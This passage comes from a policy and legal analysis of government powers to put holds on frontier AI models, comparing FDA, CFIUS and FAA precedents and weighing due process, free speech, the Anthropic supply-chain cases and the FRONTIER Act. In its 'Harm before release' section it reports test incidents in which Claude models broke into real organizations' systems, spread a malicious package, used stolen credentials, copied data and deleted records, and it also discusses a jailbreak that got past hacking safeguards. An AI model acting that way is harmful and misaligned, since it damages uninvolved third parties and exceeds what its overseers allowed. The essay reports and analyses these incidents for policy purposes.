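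The government's interest was also strong. Thousands of strangers could use Fable, and officials had learned of the jailbreak only the evening before. A judge would be reluctant to say that they had to leave the model running for weeks while both sides prepared expert reports. But several protections would have taken hours or days:

- a written statement of the danger, with the unclassified evidence, much of which was already in Amazon's report;
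- a day for the company to reply, before the order or immediately after it;
- a test of the same prompts on weaker public models;
- a review within five days by an official who had no part in the original decision;
- an expiry date, with written reasons for any extension.

Only a chance to reply before the order would have delayed it, and only by a day. A court would therefore probably accept the initial shutdown if officials could document the urgency, but it would find it much harder to accept more than two weeks without a formal review. Commerce would answer that its staff talked with Anthropic almost daily. In *Ralls*, talks were not enough because the company did not know what evidence it had to rebut. Anthropic eventually learned enough about the technique to test it and build a fix, so its complaint about not knowing the evidence would weaken as the talks went on. It could still argue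 that no neutral party ever decided whether the order was justified. Under *Hesai*, it would not have to prove that a hearing would have changed the result.

### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment limits a hold only if it restricts speech. The oldest cases on software come from the 1990s, when the government required a license to export strong encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that his source code was protected expression. It also ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which canceled the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling.

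*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for his class. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

Model weights fit these cases awkwardly. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but not the weights, because weights instruct a machine rather than other people. They compare weights to object code and read *Bernstein* as denying it protection, but the panel left open whether object code is protected. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them has a better claim to be communicating than a company that keeps them on its servers.

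A model's outputs are easier to see as speech, since they are mostly text, and Americans have a right to receive information as well as to express it. Mark and Scher would protect the outputs as the user's speech, without treating the model as a speaker. Courts have not settled the point. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

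A hold stops access to the whole service. Commerce's best argument is that it regulates a product's function. Officials objected to Fable because it could find and exploit software flaws, and on this view a tool for breaking into computers does not get the same speech protection as a newspaper just because it produces text. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) supports this argument. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expression, but still upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did.

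The developer can reply that Fable also wrote letters, explained science and answered questions about politics, and that the order stopped all of this to prevent a small number of dangerous answers. A total hold is harder to defend than a partial one, because officials could have asked for a filter on hacking requests and left the rest available. The reason officials consider an answer dangerous also matters. Code that breaks into a computer does harm when someone runs it, whereas a political argument can do harm only by persuading people. A hold imposed because a model criticized the president would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

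*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) suggests how a court might handle an order aimed at function. After the emergency-powers ban failed, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, although about 170 million Americans used the app. The Court assumed that the law affected speech but applied a moderate test, because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on Americans, a goal unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok. Under that test, the government must have an important interest and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The justices gave weight to officials' predictions about security and did not require Congress to address every other app that collects data.

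That last point would weaken Anthropic's complaint that comparable models stayed on sale. But Congress passed the TikTok law after hearings and classified briefings, and the law specified how the owner could keep the app available. Courts would probably defer less to a letter from one cabinet secretary with no public findings or conditions for lifting the hold.

If a court treated a hold as a prior restraint based on content, officials would have to follow a stricter procedure. Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a state board before showing them. Ronald Freedman was convicted of showing a film without submitting it, although the state admitted it would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that a censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and that the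 court must decide promptly. Lutnick's letter met none of these conditions. Anthropic's draft bill would largely meet them, because the government would have to petition a judge. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave the developer to start the lawsuit and wait up to 45 days before ordinary review.

The Court has since held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a permit system unrelated to the content of speech does not need the *Freedman* safeguards. Whether a hold on a model needs them therefore depends on how courts resolve the dispute over function. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system with adequate procedures even if models count as speech, which seems right for a narrow hold aimed at hacking ability.

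Free-speech law could also apply to requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable books and hinted at prosecution. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the Supreme Court treated the notices as censorship. To rely on this precedent, OpenAI would have had to show that it reasonably understood the White House's request as a threat, even though it publicly described its cooperation as voluntary.

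### Motive and deference in the supply-chain cases

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over two contract terms that barred the military from using Claude, the company's family of models, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that could force it to supply the model. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

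Anthropic challenged one designation and the wider bans in California, and the other designation in Washington, because the two statutes send cases to different courts. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for the company on nearly everything. She found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Their remaining reason was a lack of "trust", which they linked to Anthropic's criticism of them in the press. Lin concluded that they had punished the company for its speech. Officials had also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security and kept negotiating with it, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that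 she permanently barred enforcement.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way on the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. He pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes blocked government users' requests, and that the two sides had disagreed about Claude's use in an overseas operation. He found no due process violation because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and then let Anthropic contest it.

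The judges also disagreed about the statute, which defines a supply-chain risk as a danger that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant hostile actors who work by deception. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained the threats it had in mind. Even when judges read a statute for themselves, as *Loper Bright* requires, they may find that it gives the government broad powers.

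The two rulings reflect different attitudes to deference, though they don't directly contradict each other, since they concern different statutes and Lin was also judging much wider bans. Lin wanted evidence that the fear of sabotage was real. The majority in Washington said that assessments of national security call for "more deference". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the argument in May. If a model's unpredictability were enough to justify action, officials could act against any developer. The written opinion is narrower because it relies on facts specific to Anthropic.

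A challenge to a hold would probably go to judges in Washington, so the ruling there matters more. But it is an imperfect guide, because the Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, and any buyer can refuse a product whose terms it dislikes. A hold stops other people from buying, which is a greater intrusion and should require better evidence.

Anthropic would also find it harder to prove retaliation over Fable than over the designation. Even if a company shows that its speech was a reason for the government's action, officials can win by proving they would have acted anyway. For the action in June, they could cite a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The earlier quarrel and the lack of action against comparable models would support suspicion of retaliation, but nothing public from June is as damaging to the government as the statements officials made in February.

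The Washington ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

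### Why a company with a strong case may negotiate

Courts are slow compared with how long a hold lasts. Anthropic filed its Washington case on March 9 and asked for an emergency suspension two days later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court took four weeks to refuse and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" of financial loss to one company. The final ruling took 200 days, even on an accelerated schedule. The California court was quicker and granted temporary relief in late March.

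Suppose a company expects talks to end a hold after N days and a court to rule on an emergency request after C days. If its chance of winning is w, suing saves it about w × (N − C) days, or nothing if C is at least N. The hold on Fable lasted 18 days, roughly as long as the faster of the two courts took, so even a company certain to win would have saved almost no time by suing in June.

Secrecy also makes a hold harder to challenge. An "is informed" letter is confidential, and a company may not know what evidence officials have. A lawsuit can force officials to disclose some of it, as in California, where Anthropic first learned the factual basis for its designation. But the company has to sue before it can judge how strong its case is, and a judge may see classified material that the company's lawyers cannot.

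A developer also depends on the same officials for its next model, export licenses and government contracts, so cooperating can bring benefits as well as avoid penalties. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading companies may welcome a partnership with the White House because it helps them shape the rules and keep smaller rivals out. This may partly explain why the industry has been patient with voluntary review, though it doesn't fit well with OpenAI's complaint about the delay to GPT-5.6.

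Anthropic sued the Pentagon, so dependence does not always keep a company out of court. The two disputes differed in what Anthropic could get by negotiating. The Pentagon wanted the company to abandon two limits Anthropic considered essential, and Anthropic estimated that the bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Commerce wanted a fix for a jailbreak and some promises about testing, much of which Anthropic was willing to give.

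A lawsuit over a hold can continue after the hold ends. In *Hesai*, the court decided a challenge to an old listing even after the Pentagon had issued a new one, because the old listing might still hurt the company's reputation and officials might skip the hearing again. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose his order, so Anthropic could have made a similar argument after July 1. But by then it had its product back and little reason to reopen the dispute.

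## Which features of the precedents suit frontier models

The table compares the three older regimes with the export-control order of June 2026 and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the commerce secretary put a hold on a model's release.

| Question | Clinical hold | CFIUS | Aircraft grounding | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it? | FDA division director | Committee suspends; president prohibits | FAA | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary |
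| On what finding? | Unreasonable risk, or too little information | Risk to national security | Emergency or unsafe condition | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Notice and reasons? | Talks first unless urgent; written reasons within 30 days | Unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before a prohibition | No notice needed; directives give written reasons | Hours of calls, then a letter | Notice first unless urgent; written basis |
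| How long? | No maximum | Up to 120 days to decide; a prohibition can be permanent | Until repaired or lifted | No limit; lasted 18 days | 45 days, then renewable terms of up to 90 |
| Lifting conditions? | Correct the stated deficiencies | Clearance or binding conditions | Listed repairs, sometimes published late | None stated | Stated in the order |
| Who reviews it? | FDA managers, then a court | Federal appeals court; only procedure if the president decided | Federal appeals court | Courts, very narrowly | Department hearing, then a court |

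### A bypass reported two days after release

Suppose a developer releases a model on a Monday and keeps the weights on its own servers. On Wednesday, a respected security firm shows the government that a certain way of phrasing requests gets past the model's safeguards against use in hacking. The developer calls the flaw minor. Suppose also that each set of rules applied to AI models, with Wednesday as day 1.

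| Rules | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | A division director can stop use by telephone, after trying to discuss it unless the danger is immediate | Written reasons are due | The hold continues if the developer's answer is incomplete; it can appeal to managers or sue |
| CFIUS | The committee can suspend use once it has analyzed the risk | The first-stage review still has 15 days to run | The investigation normally ends; the president may get 15 more days |
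| Aircraft grounding | The FAA can stop use without notice | Use resumes if the developer has completed an approved repair | The same; a court can review the order |
| June 2026 order | The commerce secretary can send a letter | Nobody has to review or renew it | Nobody has to review or renew it |
| FRONTIER Act | The secretary can issue a provisional order, without notice if urgent | The hearing decision is due the next day if the developer applied at once | A final order may be in force; a court can set it aside |

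The CFIUS rules fit frontier models worst. The committee has to finish a three-part risk analysis before it can suspend a transaction, and the intelligence report alone can take 30 days. Its promise not to reopen a cleared case is a bigger obstacle. If officials had cleared a model before release, they could not act on a flaw discovered later unless the developer had misled them or broken its conditions. The promise makes sense for a purchase, because the buyer is usually much the same company a year later. But people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards for as long as it is in use.

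Under the FDA's rules, a division director can stop a trial, but only a cabinet secretary can suspend a marketed drug at once. Which rule suits a new model depends on whether its release is more like a trial or a drug on sale. The trial rules would fit better if few people depended on the model in its first days, but AI products spread much faster than drugs. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's complaint about the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and Fable was three days old at the time.

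Section 8 lets the secretary act on day 1, but only against a present or impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and one working bypass would not obviously meet that threshold. Unless the secretary provides otherwise, an order under the House of Representatives bill also covers any modified version of the model, so a repaired version stays on hold until the secretary lifts the order. This stops a developer from making a trivial change and releasing the model again under a new name. If the order covers only deployment, outside testers could still check the repair during the hold, because the bill does not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment.

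### Harm before release

The hypothetical begins with a release, but some of the clearest harm of 2026 came from models being tested. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

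According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that, in a separate incident, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

A hold on release would not have prevented any of these incidents. A law that demands more testing could cause more of them unless it also sets security rules for the testers. The models being tested lacked the safeguards that protect public products. Anthropic found that Fable's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

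A power that covers internal use, as section 8 does, helps only if officials know what is happening inside the company. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator. Its explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for part of the simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Officials relying on the first account might have required a properly isolated test network, which would have fixed the immediate cause but not the models' behavior.

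The FDA can put a drug trial on hold when information is missing, and a similar power over AI releases would help correct this imbalance. Officials could briefly hold a model's release if its developer refused to hand over test records. The law would need to list those records in advance, because officials could otherwise keep asking for more.

### The default and the evidence

If an agency doesn't respond, a model on the developer's servers should stay available, because a rule that treats silence as refusal gives a slow or understaffed agency a veto. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described this danger in his June 26 essay for FAI, arguing that officials would refuse every developer who asked because they had no standard for a safe release.

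Models with published weights need a different default, since no later order can recall the copies. A notice period like the FDA's 30 days would give officials one chance to object, and the developer could publish if they did not. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against prior approval, puts the typical life of a model at 10 to 15 months, so a 30-day wait would use up 7 to 10 percent of it. The loss could be greater for a company that charges for access, since, as Ball notes, developers earn back much of the training cost in the first few months. The loss could be close to zero if the developer gives notice while still finishing the model. The wait seems reasonable for the few models capable enough to matter.

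The standard of evidence is harder to settle. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between testing whether a model lets an adversary do materially more than existing tools allow and testing only whether it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defense of Fable depended on the first approach, because weaker models could reproduce the exploit. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second, since a capability that has spread cannot be taken back and proof that it is new may arrive too late. He also expects agencies to lean toward the second approach because it is easier to administer.

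Comparing a model with its rivals helps officials estimate how much harm a hold would prevent. Let H₁ be the expected harm over the next month if the model stays available, and H₀ the expected harm if officials hold it and attackers use the next best tool. The hold prevents H₁ − H₀. If a small, older model writes the same exploit code on request, the difference is close to zero, even if H₁ is large. The difference also shrinks as rivals catch up, so a hold that prevents a lot of harm in June may prevent very little by September. But H₀ should reflect only the tools that attackers can actually use. A rival model with the same ability and working safeguards is a poor substitute for one whose safeguards have failed.

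Officials cannot finish comparing the model with what attackers can already do on day 1, and they shouldn't have to. They should be able to start a short hold once government testers reproduce the bypass and see it unlock a serious capability. Before extending the hold, officials should have to show that the model adds to what attackers could already do. Section 8 has the right two stages, a preliminary determination and then a full finding, but it doesn't clearly require the comparison at either. When a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the capability alone is a better test, because a mistaken release can't be undone.

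### Partial holds and expiry dates

The FDA often bars new patients from a trial while existing ones stay on the drug. The equivalent for a model would be to block hacking requests, or send them to a weaker model, and leave everything else running. Anthropic's repaired version of Fable already works this way. Limiting a hold like this matters more for a general-purpose model than for a drug, because the model has far more harmless uses. A developer might need a few days to build such a filter, so a complete shutdown could still be necessary at first.

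Vetted users have a strong claim to keep access, particularly when the danger is hacking, because cutting them off takes away defenders' best tool while attackers still have others. Allied governments were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the June order cut them off, according to Just Security. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country dependent on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight".

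Ball objects to trusted access as a lasting arrangement. He argues that access would go mostly to people who already hold economic and political power, and that developers need large numbers of ordinary users to learn which safeguards work. He thinks wide use of Fable would have let Anthropic make its safeguards less restrictive without making them less safe. Both arguments are good reasons to end trusted access when a hold ends. The first is also a reason to publish the criteria for choosing who gets it.

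An expiry date on a hold matters more for models than for drugs or aircraft, because a held model loses its value quickly. The two American holds so far lasted 18 and 13 days. An initial limit of two weeks would have covered all of the GPT-5.6 review and most of the time Anthropic needed to repair Fable, so the 45 days in section 8 seem longer than necessary. But two cases are limited evidence, and a deeper flaw could take longer to fix. Officials should therefore be able to extend a hold, but only if they put new findings in writing.

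Deadlines also need protection against restarts like those that prolong CFIUS and FDA reviews. Section 8 bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but it does not limit how many times the secretary can renew a final order. Once the secretary has refused a request to lift the order, the secretary may also summarily refuse the next request if it contains nothing new.

### Lifting conditions when no safeguard is perfect

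Governments should make lifting a hold on a model conditional on its results in agreed tests. Mechanics could check a grounded 737-9 against a list of repairs, but nobody can write a list of fixes that would make a model's safeguards unbreakable.

A high blocking rate can be misleading by itself. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of attempts, close to the rate Anthropic reported for Fable, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times then has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. If the company suspends an account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent per account. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker can open more accounts. Even so, officials should care about how fast the company notices repeated attempts as well as how often the filter blocks them.

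Suitable conditions for the hypothetical bypass might be that:

- the repair blocks the reported technique and close variants at a stated rate, in tests by someone other than the developer;
- the developer detects and suspends accounts that keep trying, within a stated time;
- new testers spend a fixed number of hours without recovering the same dangerous ability;
- the filter refuses no more than a stated share of harmless requests, as China's standard for chatbots already requires.

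These conditions all concern the flaw that caused the hold, and a developer could tell when it had met them. It could never satisfy a demand to prove that no other bypass exists.

### Who checks the officials

CAISI lacks the National Transportation Safety Board's independence. By Anthropic's account, CAISI had already judged Fable's safeguards strong, so finding them inadequate would have meant admitting a mistake. According to Ball, CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring, and he doubts that government pay can attract enough experts.

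Private evaluators could supply the expertise, but a developer that chooses its own evaluator may pick a lenient one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this problem in its June policy framework. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators on the rigor of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases. METR's investigation of the test incidents shows how much access a reviewer needs. The agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The first phase lasts eight weeks, but someone reviewing an emergency hold would need similar access within days.

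The safety board's five-day check on whether an emergency exists is the best precedent for speed, because a panel can answer that narrow question without deciding everything else in dispute. Anthropic's framework offered another option. Officials could restrict a model at once if catastrophe were imminent, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This deals with both kinds of error better than section 8, which leaves the first hearing to the secretary's own department. It also seems better than the bill Anthropic was circulating by October, which would require officials to persuade a judge before any hold began. A judge would still need technical help, which the independent evaluator could provide.

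The same framework would apply the same standards to all covered models of equivalent capability. Testers can check for unequal treatment quickly by running the reported prompts on rival models. If several rivals fail, strict equality would require officials to hold all of them, which could take good tools away from defenders everywhere at once, or to hold none. A more practical rule would require officials to explain in writing why they held one model and not similar ones. A more capable underlying model could be a sufficient reason.

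Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests what models can do, but he finds no published standard linking test findings to restrictions, so developers can't tell which results will lead to a hold. Officials could publish such a standard in advance without revealing any particular flaw. When they impose a hold, they could immediately name the type of danger and its severity, but keep the method of exploiting the flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, because a full description would teach others to use it. Section 8 would not require officials to disclose even the type and severity of the danger for a provisional order that lapsed.

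### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Officials could have all these powers without having to approve any model before release. Whether they should also approve models is an older debate, usually about an "FDA for AI". Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts and compared AI models with the riskiest class of medical devices. It found the models at least as complex and more novel, and recommended requiring approval before sale, with outside audits and the burden of proof on the developer. It also conceded that compliance costs could favor large companies, and that the FDA mostly judges devices in narrow uses, while a general-purpose model has no fixed use to test.

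The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, argued that the FDA's approach works best for finished applications, where a tester can check whether a product does its job safely. It said the approach could be unworkable for the models those applications are built on. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's review times, argued that simple approval rules would fit frontier models badly, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm.

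The idea returned in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they had been "proven safe". The essay Out of Control replied that the FDA's delays have caused many thousands of deaths, and that delaying a general-purpose model would hold back the whole economy. It added that start-ups could not survive the wait and that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech resembles censorship. The evidence on deaths comes mainly from drug approvals that take years, so it counts more against full licensing than against a 30-day review. But the essay is right that "proven safe" is not a usable standard, because testers can show whether a model passed a particular test, but not that it is safe in every use.

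Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, was more worried about leverage. If the government can block a developer's revenue, he argued, officials can demand safeguards against cyberweapons today and changes to the model's political opinions later. He pointed to China's registry, which began as a light requirement, and preferred voluntary testing by CAISI. The conditions on US Steel's name and headquarters support his fear. But voluntary testing looks like weaker protection against this leverage than it did in May, because the White House delayed GPT-5.6 in June through a formally voluntary process.

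In May, Ball and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, had also proposed voluntary testing. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed that plan in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, along with the executive branch's lack of clear authority to require testing and whether licensing was inevitable anyway.

The leading developers then backed regulation, in different forms. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* took the FAA as its model. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers, with voluntary reviews that could become compulsory.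 Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum, like the UN's nuclear agency, that would certify companies and countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that under OpenAI's June proposal the evaluator could not block a release.

Axios reports a suspicion that a complicated approval process would most benefit the companies with the most lawyers and security staff. Anthropic's framework partly avoids this problem by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. But this exemption would let a smaller company publish the weights of a dangerous model without any review.

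The FAA is in one respect a better guide than the FDA, because regulators routinely ground approved aircraft and nobody treats the original approval as final. Aviation also has detailed design standards that a manufacturer can meet, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet. Until it does, an official asked to approve every release would have to rely on judgment, and Loesel's worry about leverage is strongest in that situation. Review before release is easier to defend if it applies only to the publication of weights and checks only for a short list of named dangers. The Center for American Progress takes a compatible position, accepting a temporary power to restrict models provided Congress attaches disclosure, court review and perhaps the ability to override the president.

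### Liability, reporting and audits

Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. He argues that a developer produces many models and may soon update them daily or give each user a different version, so an order that names one model could quickly fail to cover the models in use. Under his plan, the government would license private auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety plans and how they use AI to build better AI. Certified companies might receive a safe harbor, which is protection from some lawsuits, or preference in government contracts. Ball accepts that auditors would at first hold developers only to the developers' own standards, but he expects those standards to improve with experience. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI.

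One advantage of liability over a hold is that a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to fix a flaw at once, and no official has to guess how dangerous the flaw is. But this incentive is weaker if the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or if victims cannot show which model an attacker used. A safe harbor weakens it further. Anthropic's framework rejects one, so compliance with federal rules would not shield a developer from state-law claims. The FRONTIER Act would let victims sue evaluators only for willful misconduct. That may persuade more firms to evaluate models, but it leaves the loss of a license as the main penalty for a careless audit.

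Mandatory reporting would be of limited help. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, by which time the hypothetical bypass could have spread widely. The period also begins only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to suspect it. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, so a reporting rule would not have revealed it any sooner, though an auditor with access to the test records might have.

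Audits are therefore better than holds for finding problems inside a company, and without them officials would not know what to stop. They are much less useful on day 1 of the hypothetical. An auditor can tell the developer to repair the model and can withdraw its certificate if the developer refuses, but the model stays online until the developer changes its mind or someone with legal authority orders the developer to take it offline.
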